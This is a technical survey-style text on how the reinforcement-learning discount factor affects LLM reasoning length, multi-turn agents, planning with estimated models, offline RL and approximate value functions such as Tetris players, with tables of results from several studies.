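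Two common reasons for discounting also don't apply to language models. First, generated texts have a maximum length, so the return is finite without a discount. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls γ = 1 standard and mathematically sound for this reason. Second, many current methods do not bootstrap. In *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely. GRPO has no value function and so normally has no discount, as *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) points out.

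The drawback is that a correct answer earns the same reward at 200 tokens as at 20,000, though the longer one takes far more compute to produce. The survey suggests setting γ below 1 as a simple way to control length, and in mid-2026 it still described the idea as "largely unexplored".

### Discounting by token

Ayoub and colleagues tried it with GRPO. They discounted only the reward for correctness, and only by the number of reasoning tokens K:

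$$R = \gamma^{K}\, r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The researchers did not discount the second reward, which is for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format, or the tokens of the final answer. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The models sometimes left out formatting tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

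They also penalized large changes from a recent copy of the model, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason. They kept the total number of training tokens comparable, having the discounted model generate more answers when necessary.

The theory didn't tell them which γ to use, so they searched for the lowest value that kept accuracy on the training problems at the undiscounted level. These are the results on test problems:

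| Model | Test | Accuracy (%), γ = 1 → discounted | Mean length in tokens | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 | −13% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 | −22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 | −37% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 | −37% |
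| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 | −43% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 | −21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 | −16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 | −14% |

Answers became shorter in every case, and accuracy never fell by much more than one point. The apparent gains in accuracy are weak evidence, because some of the tests are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain there amounts to 1.6 problems. Accuracy also stayed stable partly because of how the researchers chose γ. In separate runs with a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy. The models had been writing more than they needed to, and a suitable γ removed some of the excess.

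Kassenaar and colleagues found a problem with combining this kind of discount with GRPO. Suppose a group contains two correct answers, of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, and γ is 0.99999. Their rewards are 0.990 and 0.989. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns this tiny difference into scores of +1 and −1, the same scores it gives a group with one right and one wrong answer. When all the answers are correct, GRPO therefore favors the shorter one as strongly as it would favor a right answer over a wrong one, and moving γ closer to 1 hardly weakens this preference. The theory in which accuracy comes first assumes that a small penalty for length stays small, which is not true after this normalization.

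They fix this by leaving out the division. They also replace the single discount with three modes, and the model chooses one at the start of each answer. A correct answer of L tokens receives a reward of 1.3 × 0.99984ᴸ in the briefest mode, 1.2 × 0.99994ᴸ in the middle one, and 1 at any length in the longest. The briefest mode gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, and the middle one from there up to about 3,000. In the two shorter modes, an answer that runs past a fixed limit counts as wrong.

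On 500 competition problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used 41% fewer tokens per answer (2,811, down from 4,796), while its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The model chose the brief modes mostly for easy problems. It used 76% fewer tokens on school mathematics but only 12% fewer on the much harder AIME problems. These results can't be attributed to the discount alone, because the researchers switched it off for the last third of training and relied on the length limits and a term that balanced the use of the modes.

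Other methods apply the discount at different points in the calculation. According to Kassenaar and colleagues, GRPO-LEAD compares each answer's length with the rest of its group before shaping the reward, so it treats groups of long answers and groups of short answers similarly. GRPO-λ applies its decay after the group comparison and concentrates the update on later tokens.

### Discounting by turn

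Language models that use tools work in *turns*. In each turn, the model writes an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result. A turn may contain hundreds of tokens, so a discount per turn can correspond to a much weaker discount per token. At 300 tokens per turn, a discount factor of 0.95 per turn equals about 0.99983 per token.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares γ = 0.95 with γ = 1 on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests across several simulated apps. One request might be to move a wake-up alarm and turn off the others. Automatic checks determine whether the agent has succeeded. ProCredit reruns these checks after every turn during training and rewards the agent for each additional check that passes, on top of the reward for completing the task.

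| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call a *length tax*. One extra turn delays all later rewards and reduces the credit of every earlier turn by 1−γ times the discounted value of those rewards. At γ = 0.95, the reduction is 5% for each extra turn, whether or not that turn was useful. In groups where every attempt had succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit more than 90% of the time at γ = 0.95. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the share was between 5% and 16%.

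The agents learned to take fewer turns on both easy and hard tasks. With the discount, the 9-billion-parameter model took 24 turns on hard tasks instead of 31, and its success rate on them fell from 19% to 10%. Its success rate also fell from 79% to 65% on medium tasks and from 95% to 89% on easy ones.

Discounting also changed how the method divided credit within an attempt, so the preference for brevity may not explain the whole loss. To help separate the two effects, the researchers discounted only the groups in which every attempt succeeded, where the agent has nothing left to learn about how to succeed rather than fail. The 9-billion model then completed 73.6% of tasks and the 35-billion model 74.3%. These drops account for a little under half of the 9-billion model's loss and about a third of the 35-billion model's. The 4-billion model's completion rate did not fall.

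Another method, GiGPO, uses γ = 0.95 per turn by default. Its success rate with the largest model rose from 57% to 74% when Ma and colleagues set γ to 1. They also cite two papers from 2025 that argue that a γ below 1 is incompatible with training that compares groups of multi-turn attempts.

The AppWorld results don't fully support that conclusion, because they compare only γ = 0.95 and γ = 1. With γ = 0.95, a success 30 turns ahead counts for 21% of its undiscounted value, which is a heavy penalty for tasks of this length. With γ = 0.995, it would count for 86%. The researchers who discounted reasoning tokens lowered γ only as far as they could without hurting training accuracy, but the AppWorld researchers did not search for such a value.

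An agent can also take too many steps when γ is 1. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, trained agents that may try an action, look at the result and go back before committing. A learned reward estimates how useful the agent's notes are for completing the task. If the notes include what the agent has just discovered, the algorithm multiplies the estimate by γ², because exploring takes one step to see something new and another to use it. With γ = 1, any increase in the estimate makes exploring worthwhile, but with γ = 0.9 the factor is 0.81, so the estimate must rise by more than 23%.

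The researchers varied γ from 0.5 to 1.0 in four environments: household tasks described in text, online shopping, Android apps and desktop software. The average number of steps rose with γ in all of them:

| γ | ALFWorld (household) | WebShop (shopping) | AndroidWorld | OSWorld (desktop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.7 | 17.3 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 19.8 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
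| 0.95 | 31.8 | 27.6 | 30.9 | 29.4 |
| 1.0 | 43.9 | 38.7 | 44.8 | 42.6 |

Hua and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.9 throughout. Agents explored too little at lower values, and at much higher values they gathered redundant information that led to worse decisions. The trend is more reliable than the exact step counts, since the paper's comparison with other methods gives 58.5 steps for ALFWorld and 33.2 for WebShop.

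The two studies favour different settings partly because their rewards differ. On AppWorld, a turn that only looks something up earns no reward by itself, so an agent with γ = 1 gains nothing by adding such turns. Hua and colleagues reward information directly, so without a penalty the agent has a reason to keep collecting it.

### What 2,000 more tokens are worth

Suppose a model can answer a question in 1,000 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or in 3,000 tokens and be right 85% of the time. With a discount per token, the longer answer is better only if

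$$0.85\,\gamma^{3000} > 0.80\,\gamma^{1000},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma > (0.80/0.85)^{1/2000}\approx 0.99997$$

The effective horizon at this threshold is about 33,000 tokens, eleven times the length of the longer answer. Even at γ = 0.9999, the shorter answer is worth 0.72 and the longer one 0.63, so the model should choose the shorter one.

Designers can also penalize length explicitly, by subtracting a fixed amount c from the reward for each token. The longer answer is then better if 0.85 − 3000c is more than 0.80 − 1000c, which means c must be below 0.000025. At that threshold, one more correct answer is worth 40,000 extra tokens, and a smaller c makes it worth more. People can judge whether this trade-off is reasonable. If a million tokens cost $10, the 40,000 extra tokens cost 40 cents.

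A user who arrives at γ this way has made it part of the problem. If tokens became cheaper, they would raise γ and accept longer answers. In the experiments with discounted reasoning tokens, γ was a setting of the learner, because the researchers chose it to keep accuracy at its undiscounted level and would have rejected any value that traded accuracy for speed. On AppWorld, the score counts only completed tasks, so the evaluation discount is 1. The 0.95 was therefore also a setting of the learner, and it lowered the score. The 0.9 for exploring agents is a mixture of the two, since the researchers weighed success against the number of steps but did not derive the value from a price.

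Under a single γ, the best policy can still spend more tokens on hard questions than on easy ones. At γ = 0.9999, raising the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 96% justifies about 100 extra tokens, while raising it from 20% to 60% justifies about 11,000. Kassenaar and colleagues object that a single γ pushes answers to easy and hard questions to be equally brief. This objection is stronger as a description of training than of the best policy, because a model may learn to be brief in general before it learns when a short answer is enough. The AppWorld agents cut turns even on the hard tasks that needed them.

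Ayoub and colleagues call a small penalty per step equivalent to discounting in tasks of this kind. The two agree closely when every attempt succeeds, but they differ when attempts fail. Under discounting, a wrong answer has a return of 0 whether it took 100 tokens or 16,000, whereas the penalty lowers the return with every token. Users pay for wrong answers too, and these tend to be longer than correct ones.

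The difference matters most on hard questions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success if it spends 8,000 tokens, and no chance if it gives up at once. With γ = 0.99997 the attempt is worth about 0.08, so the model should try. With a penalty of 0.000025 per token it is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the model should give up. If the penalty is the user's real price, giving up is correct, because at these odds each correct answer takes an average of 80,000 tokens and the user would pay for only 40,000. If the designer only wanted to trim unnecessary reasoning, discounting is safer, since it never ranks an answer with no chance of success above a long attempt with some chance.

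## Why a lower discount factor helps when data are limited

A lower guidance discount can help when the planner has to estimate the model from data, because a long horizon magnifies chance errors in the estimates. It can't improve a plan made with an exact model and scored on a discounted sum.

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Action A gives an immediate reward of 1 and action B gives none. Either action then has a 50% chance of leading to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and a 50% chance of leading to a bad state, which gives none. A is therefore better by 1 at any discount factor. The planner estimates these probabilities from four tries of each action, in which A happened to lead to the good state once and B three times. With γ = 0.99, reaching the good state is worth 99, so the planner values A at 1 + 0.25 × 99 = 25.75 and B at 0.75 × 99 = 74.25,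 and it chooses B. With γ = 0.6, reaching the good state is worth only 1.5, so the values are 1.375 and 1.125, and the planner correctly chooses A.

Over all possible records of this size, a planner with γ = 0.99 chooses B 36% of the time, and one with γ = 0.6 chooses it 3.5% of the time. The first planner is *overfitting*, meaning it plans as if chance patterns in a small sample held in general.

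But the record might have been right. If B really led to the good state 75% of the time and A only 25%, a planner that chose A would lose 48.5 under an evaluation discount of 0.99. A lower γ makes the planner disregard differences in where actions lead, whether or not they are real, so it helps only if the data are too poor to show which differences are real.

### How γ limits the choice of policies

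Jiang and colleagues compare planning with supervised learning, in which a program fits a rule to labelled examples. If the program can choose from a very flexible set of rules, it can find one that matches the noise in a small sample, so designers restrict the set. In planning, the program chooses a policy instead of a rule, and γ restricts which policies it could ever choose.

Their planner knows the rewards R and estimates the transition probabilities T by counting. It then plans as if the estimates were exact, which is called *certainty equivalence*. For a given γ, they consider every policy that would be optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities:

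$$\Pi_{R,\gamma}=\{\pi : \pi \text{ is optimal under } R \text{ and } \gamma \text{ for some } T\}$$

With |S| states and |A| actions, they prove three things about this set:

- At γ = 0 it contains exactly one policy, if each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward.
- Raising γ never removes a policy from it.
- For some γ below 1 it contains at least |A| to the power |S|−2 policies, unless the highest available reward is the same in every state.

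The proof of the second claim adds self-loops to the problem. Take a policy that is optimal for some T with discount factor γ, and let γ′ be higher. Now slow the world down, so that on each step the state stays the same with probability α and otherwise changes according to T. If

$$\alpha=\frac{1-\gamma/\gamma'}{1-\gamma}$$

then the value of every policy under γ′ in the slower world is its old value times (1−γ)/(1−γ′). All policies keep their ranking, so the same one is still optimal. Going from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, α is about 0.91. The agent spends 11 steps in each state on average, and every value is ten times as high.

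For the third claim, they take the state with the highest reward and another state whose best reward is lower, and make it impossible to leave either. They then pick any policy for the remaining states and set the transitions so that the policy's action always leads to the better of these two states and every other action leads to the worse one. With γ close enough to 1, the difference in later rewards outweighs any immediate reward, so the chosen policy is optimal.

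Jiang and colleagues describe |A|^(|S|−2) policies as "almost all" of the possible policies. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is 256 out of 1,024, or a quarter. However, their bound on the loss depends on the logarithm of the number of policies, and the logarithm of 256 is 80% of the logarithm of 1,024.

The argument assumes that the rewards are known, because with a suitable choice of rewards, any policy can be optimal at any γ. For unknown rewards, the paper uses *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well a set of functions can match random noise. This complexity rose with γ in the paper's simulations, but the paper does not prove that it always does.

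### A bound with two terms

From this count they derive a bound on the planning loss. If the planner has n observations of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1−η,

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\eta}}$$

The first term is the most value the agent can lose by planning with a discount factor γ below the evaluation discount when its model is exact. It falls to zero as γ rises to the evaluation discount, and more data do not change it.

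The second term comes from errors in the model. The planner's estimate of the average value of the next state can be wrong by an amount proportional to the largest possible value, R_max/(1−γ), and inversely proportional to the square root of n. These errors add up over the effective horizon, which contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ). The number of candidate policies also rises with γ. The second term therefore grows quickly with γ and shrinks with more data, so the γ that minimizes the whole bound rises as data accumulate.

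The bound is far too loose to use for setting γ. In a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, rewards of at most 1 and an evaluation discount of 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. Yet with 20 observations of each action in each state, the bound's second term at γ = 0.9 is about 117, at 95% confidence and counting all 1,024 policies. The bound is lowest at γ = 0.9 only with about 11,000 observations of each action in each state, and it then guarantees a loss of at most 95. Even when the bound is lowest at an intermediate γ, the actual loss may be lowest at a different γ, so the evidence for using an intermediate γ comes from experiments.

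### Experiments with estimated models

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to five of the states, with random probabilities, and the average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. The evaluation discount was 0.99. For each problem, they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten random actions each. The smallest data sets average 2.5 observations per state-action pair, and the largest average 25. They then planned with eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and measured the resulting loss in the true problem.

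The loss curves were U-shaped. Averaged over all problems, the best guidance discount was between 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. It also rose within almost every problem.

A related test compared each policy's value in the estimated model with its value in the true problem, using the evaluation discount for both. As γ rose, the value in the estimated model kept improving, while the value in the true problem improved and then got worse, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

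The best γ is low partly because of the kind of problem tested. Each action moves the agent at random to one of five of the ten states, so actions differ little in their long-run effects, and a short horizon loses little. A task that requires a long plan would need a higher γ with the same amount of data. The rise in the best γ with more data is more likely to hold for other problems than the low value itself.

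A second experiment tested the same idea on a planner with an exact simulator. The planner, *UCT*, simulates many possible futures from the current state and builds a search tree from them. The tree contains only a sample of the possible futures, so it is an inaccurate model even though the simulator is exact. In the benchmark problem, RockSample, a robot crosses a grid, examines rocks from a distance and collects the valuable ones. Jiang and colleagues varied the depth of the search instead of γ. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated futures, an intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

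### Choosing γ by cross-validation

In practice nobody can measure the loss in the true problem, so Jiang and colleagues also tested *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose settings in supervised learning. They split the recorded transitions at random into three parts. For each part, they estimated a model from the other two and found a policy for each candidate γ. They evaluated these policies in a model built from the remaining part, using the evaluation discount, and chose the γ whose policies had the highest average value.

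Across 10,000 random problems, none of the fixed discount factors 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 was best at every data size. Choosing the discount factor by cross-validation came close to the best of the three at each size.

The method has a known bias, because the value of a policy is not a linear function of the transition probabilities. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step and continues after each step with probability 0.5. With an evaluation discount of 0.99, its value is 1.98. Estimating the probability from two observations gives 0, 0.5 or 1, which is correct on average. But these estimates give values of 1, 1.98 and 100, which average about 26 when weighted by their likelihood. Jiang and colleagues warn that a myopic policy may do well in a model built from few observations because such a model contains too little randomness. The bias shrinks quickly as data accumulate, but a designer needs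 this method most when data are scarce.

Choosing γ by prediction error on held-out data favours short horizons, regardless of how well the policy performs, because a lower γ makes value estimates easier to predict. *AdaGamma* tested a method that learned a separate γ for each state, between 0.9 and 0.999, from prediction errors on held-out data. In all three test environments, the average γ fell to 0.900, the lowest value allowed. On a simulated humanoid robot, the resulting agent scored 616, compared with 5,371 for the same algorithm with a fixed γ.

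### A penalty on large value estimates

Many agents learn values directly, without estimating a model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a lower γ affects these agents. They call using a lower γ *discount regularization*, after regularization, the general term for methods that reduce overfitting.

*Temporal-difference learning* estimates the values V of a fixed policy by bootstrapping. After moving from state s to s′ with reward r, it changes V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). A little algebra rewrites this error in terms of the evaluation discount:

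$$r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}\left[\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}{\gamma}r+\gamma_{\text{eval}}V(s')-V(s)-\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{\gamma}V(s)\right]$$

The first three terms in the brackets are the ordinary error for the evaluation discount, with a slightly larger reward. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero. An algorithm would get the same pull from a penalty of λV(s)² on every state it visits, with

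$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{2\gamma}$$

The factor in front of the brackets only changes the step size. For example, let the evaluation discount be 0.99 and γ be 0.9, with r = 1, V(s) = 5 and V(s′) = 10. The error on the left is 1 + 9 − 5 = 5. On the right, the reward becomes 1.1 and the pull towards zero is 0.5, so the error is (1.1 + 9.9 − 5 − 0.5)/1.1, which is also 5. The two methods therefore produce the same estimates at every step. Amit and colleagues prove similar results for learning action values and for returns that include several rewards before bootstrapping.

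If the agent stores its values in a table and visits all states equally often, the penalty is the same as *L2 regularization*, a standard penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Otherwise, the penalty on each state depends on how often the agent visits it, because the agent applies the penalty each time it updates a state. Rarely visited states are penalized less, and unvisited states are not penalized at all.

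The equivalence describes what a lower γ does but doesn't show that it helps. To find out when it does, Amit and colleagues estimated values in 1,000 random grids of 16 states, with an evaluation discount of 0.99. Three properties of the data mattered:

- With fewer trajectories, lowering γ reduced the error more.
- The benefit was greater when the data covered the states more evenly.
- It was also greater when the agent's position depended for longer on where it had started, which is known as slow mixing. A short record then covers less of the problem.

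The visit-dependent penalty is at best an incomplete explanation of the second result. It seems to fit, since the penalty does little for the states with the least data, but ordinary L2 regularization also helped more when the data were even, and it does not depend on visits.

In these grids, a lower γ and L2 regularization worked about equally well, and they worked better together. When the agent also had to improve its policy, using eight short trajectories per round, the loss was 58 with neither method, 52 with the best γ alone, 50 with the best L2 penalty alone, and 47 with both.

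Amit and colleagues then trained neural networks to control simulated robots and scored them on undiscounted return. Values of γ around 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps of experience, but lower values generally did better with less. For a four-legged robot with 100,000 steps, the best γ was 0.8. L2 regularization improved returns less than a lower γ did on some tasks and more on others, especially with little experience.

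These robot experiments are weaker evidence about overfitting than the grid experiments. In the grids, temporal-difference learning made 5,000 updates regardless of the size of the data set. The robot agents made one update per step of experience, so those with less data also had less training. A lower γ may have performed better partly because the agents could learn short-horizon values in fewer updates.

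### What a lower γ assumes about transitions

A planner with a lower γ behaves as if it had changed its model in a particular way. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, prove that planning with a guidance discount γ in an estimated model T̂ gives the same optimal policy as planning with the evaluation discount in the model

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat T+\varepsilon\,T_{\text{reg}},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}$$

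Here T_reg is any distribution over next states that does not depend on the current state or action. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already proved the case where all next states are equally likely.

In the altered model, the agent jumps to a state drawn from T_reg with probability ε on each step, regardless of its action. The expected value of the jump is the same for all actions, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The agent's choice affects only the rest of the future, which has weight 1−ε. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to a jump on about 9% of steps.

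Statisticians often guard against small samples in a similar way, by adding imaginary observations to the real ones. The imaginary observations represent a *prior*, a belief held before seeing the data. Rathnam and colleagues calculate how many imaginary transitions a lower γ amounts to for each action in each state:

$$\text{imaginary transitions}=\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{\gamma}\times\text{observed transitions}$$

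With discounts of 0.99 and 0.9, this is one imaginary transition for every ten real ones. An action that the agent has tried 100 times gets ten imaginary transitions, and an action that it has tried ten times gets one. Rathnam and colleagues therefore say that a lower γ regularizes more strongly where there are more data. More exactly, the prior's share of the final estimate stays the same, here about 9%, however much data the agent collects. A fixed prior of five imaginary transitions would be much more sensible, because its share would fall from 33% after ten tries to 5% after 100.

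The other problem is that the prior has the same next-state distribution for every action. This can be wrong, as in River Swim, a standard test problem in which an agent in a row of six states can swim left with the current towards a small reward, or right against it towards a large one. Anyone who knows the problem would expect the two actions to lead in opposite directions. When Rathnam and colleagues used a prior that encoded this expectation, the loss was lower than with a reduced γ or with a prior that treated all next states as equally likely.

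Their general remedy sets ε separately for each state and action so as to minimize the expected squared error in the transition probabilities. If T_reg gives each of the N states an equal chance, the best value is

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{K}{K+\text{observed transitions}},\qquad K=\frac{\sum_k T_k(1-T_k)}{\sum_k (1/N-T_k)^2}$$

where T_k is the true probability of moving to state k. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, K is about 1.8, so ε\* is 26% after five observations and 3% after 50. If the outcome is certain, K is zero and the planner should simply trust the data.

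The true probabilities are unknown, so the planner has to estimate K as well. Observed frequencies give a poor estimate, because an action tried only once appears to have a certain outcome. In their experiments, Rathnam and colleagues instead averaged over many transition models that were plausible given the data.

A prior of fixed size did clearly better than a lower γ on River Swim and on the random 10-state problems from Jiang and colleagues. On a grid task, the two performed similarly. Setting ε separately for each state and action came close to the best fixed prior or beat it, without tuning. In a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, a badly chosen fixed prior or γ increased the loss considerably, while setting ε separately kept it near the minimum.

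The remedy works less well for agents that learn values without a model. A version for such agents did worse than one fixed setting for all states and actions, and it did worse than the model-based methods even when the researchers supplied the true values for calculating ε. A separate discount factor for each state and action cannot replace the remedy, because when ε varies, the jump no longer has the same expected value for every action and the proof of equivalence fails.

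### When the agent cannot see the full state

Lefebvre and Durand split the planning loss differently from Jiang and colleagues. Let π\* be the best policy, π_γ the best policy for the guidance discount in the exact model, and π̂_γ the best policy for the guidance discount in the estimated model. Then

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi_\gamma}=\underbrace{\left(V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi_\gamma}\right)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\left(V^{\pi_\gamma}-V^{\hat\pi_\gamma}\right)}_{\text{variance}}$$

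The analysis computes all values in the true problem and uses the Blackwell discount factor as the evaluation discount. The bias is the loss from planning over a short horizon, which doesn't depend on the data, and the variance is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. If γ is above the Blackwell discount factor, the bias is zero, so a longer horizon brings no further benefit.

They criticize earlier bounds as loose because those bounds don't account for the structure of the problem. Their own bound on the variance, like their bound on the bias caused by myopia, depends on how much values differ between states and how much state transitions differ between the two policies. If actions have little influence on the next state, both bias and variance are small. The new bound is tighter than the one from Jiang and colleagues when the estimated model is good or γ is close to 1.

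Like their bound on the cost of myopia, the new bound cannot be used to set γ, because calculating it requires knowing the true model. It also includes the loss that the inaccurate model causes under the guidance discount, and other results are needed to bound that loss.

Lefebvre and Durand extend the analysis to *partial observability*, where the agent sees only part of the state, as with a noisy sensor. Several states may then look the same to the agent, so its predictions average over them. They prove that this averaging never increases how much actions appear to influence what happens next. It also tends to reduce the differences in value that the agent can see, if its policy would still do well in the underlying problem. Both effects lower the bound on the loss from using a short horizon.

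One study generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states each and merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 groups. The agent could not tell apart states in the same group. The Blackwell discount factor tended to be lower when there were fewer groups. With a single group, γ = 0 was enough, because the agent could not distinguish any states and could only repeat the action with the highest average reward.

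They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using the standard algorithm PPO and five values of γ from 0 to 0.98. With exact sensors, agents trained with a γ of 0.98 earned the most reward. With moderate noise, agents trained with a lower γ could do better. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task. The researchers tested nothing between 0.73 and 0.98, so we can learn little from the experiment about how far to lower γ.

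These results don't show that partial observability favours short horizons in general. In the random problems, the agent had no memory beyond its latest observation. Many partially observable tasks reward an agent for taking time to gather information and using it later. The robot in RockSample, for example, examines a rock before deciding whether to walk over to it. A short horizon can make such an agent undervalue gathering information.

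### Learning from a fixed data set

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from recorded data and cannot try actions itself. If it overestimates an action that rarely appears in the data, it cannot discover the mistake. Most offline algorithms therefore include some form of *pessimism*, such as staying close to the recorded actions or lowering the estimated values of unfamiliar ones.

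Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, find two uses for a lower γ. One is that when an algorithm is already pessimistic, a lower γ can reduce the errors that remain if the data are few or cover the problem badly. Their bound has the same two opposing terms as before, but the second also grows when the data poorly cover the situations that the best policy would meet. They note that the first term, the loss from myopia, is usually very loose in practice. The second contains an unspecified constant and a measure of coverage that depends on the unknown best policy, so this bound cannot be used to set γ either.

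To test the effect of coverage, they took 50 trajectories of moderate quality for each of three simulated robots and added as many as 100 fragments of random behaviour. The table gives results for TD3+BC, an algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Scores run roughly from 0 to 100.

| Robot | Random fragments added | Score, γ = 0.99 | Score, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
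| Walker2d | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper | 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Hopper | 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

For the first two robots, the random fragments severely hurt the agent with γ = 0.99 but did little harm to the agent with γ = 0.95. On clean data, the lower γ reduced the walker's score by ten points. Neither change had much effect on HalfCheetah. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but the largest differences are far greater than the variation between runs.

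In this experiment a lower γ became better as the data set grew, because the added data were bad. When Hu and colleagues added useful data instead, keeping 100 random fragments and increasing the number of moderate trajectories from 0 to 1,000, the best γ rose. The quantity of data alone is therefore a poor guide to γ.

The other use of a lower γ is as a form of pessimism. Hu and colleagues prove that the best policy for a lower γ is also the best policy for a cautious planner that assumes a small probability, on each step, of landing in the worst possible state. This is the altered model from Rathnam and colleagues, with a jump to the worst state instead of a typical one. The destination has no effect on the policy, so an observer cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether it is "pessimistic" or just expects to be moved at random.

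This kind of pessimism is also crude, because a lower γ adds the same risk to every action, while a careful offline algorithm is most cautious about actions that the data barely cover. Hu and colleagues give this as the reason a lower γ without other safeguards did not match the best offline algorithms.

A lower γ still helped a lot on some tasks. On recorded demonstrations of a robot hand manipulating a pen, SAC scored 97.1 with γ = 0.95 and 3.6 with γ = 0.99. With a hammer the scores were 100.6 and 65.5, and both settings failed on a task of moving an object. Hu and colleagues present these as tests without other pessimism, but the agents combined 50 separate value estimates, and the paper lists such ensembles among the pessimistic methods. The lower γ may therefore have added to existing pessimism.

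They also found that the stronger an algorithm's other safeguards are, the higher its best γ tends to be, so a value tuned for one algorithm may not suit another. The researchers could compare values of γ by running the trained agents in a simulator. Someone with only the recorded data can't do that and has to rely on an estimate from a method such as cross-validation.

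## Why a lower discount factor helps or hurts approximate value functions

Some problems have too many states for a table of values, so the agent has to use function approximation. The Tetris board, for example, has about 2²⁰⁰ possible configurations. Even with unlimited data, the approximation may get some values wrong, and γ affects both how large these errors are and how much harm they do.

### Tetris with a horizon of seven moves

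In Tetris, the player clears a line by filling a row of ten squares with falling pieces, and the game ends when the pieces reach the top. The score is the number of lines cleared. A line counts the same no matter when the player clears it, so the evaluation discount is 1.

In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) used *approximate value iteration* to train programs to play Tetris. Each program estimates the value of a board as a weighted sum of features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. During training, it repeatedly calculates new target values from the Bellman equation and adjusts the weights to fit them. Petrik and Scherrer trained ten programs for each discount factor and scored each program on 100 games.

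The programs cleared slightly more than 20,000 lines per game on average with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, compared with about 4,000 with γ = 1. The best earlier results from this family of methods were around 6,000. An effective horizon of about seven moves therefore gave about five times the score of no discounting, even though discounting is not part of the task.

### Discount error and approximation error

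Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into two parts. Let V\* with a subscript be the best possible value under that discount factor, and let π be the policy that the program derives from its approximate values. Then

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\underbrace{\max_s\left|V^*_{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}(s)-V^*_{\gamma}(s)\right|}_{\text{discount error}}+\underbrace{\max_s\left|V^*_{\gamma}(s)-V^{\pi}_{\gamma}(s)\right|}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

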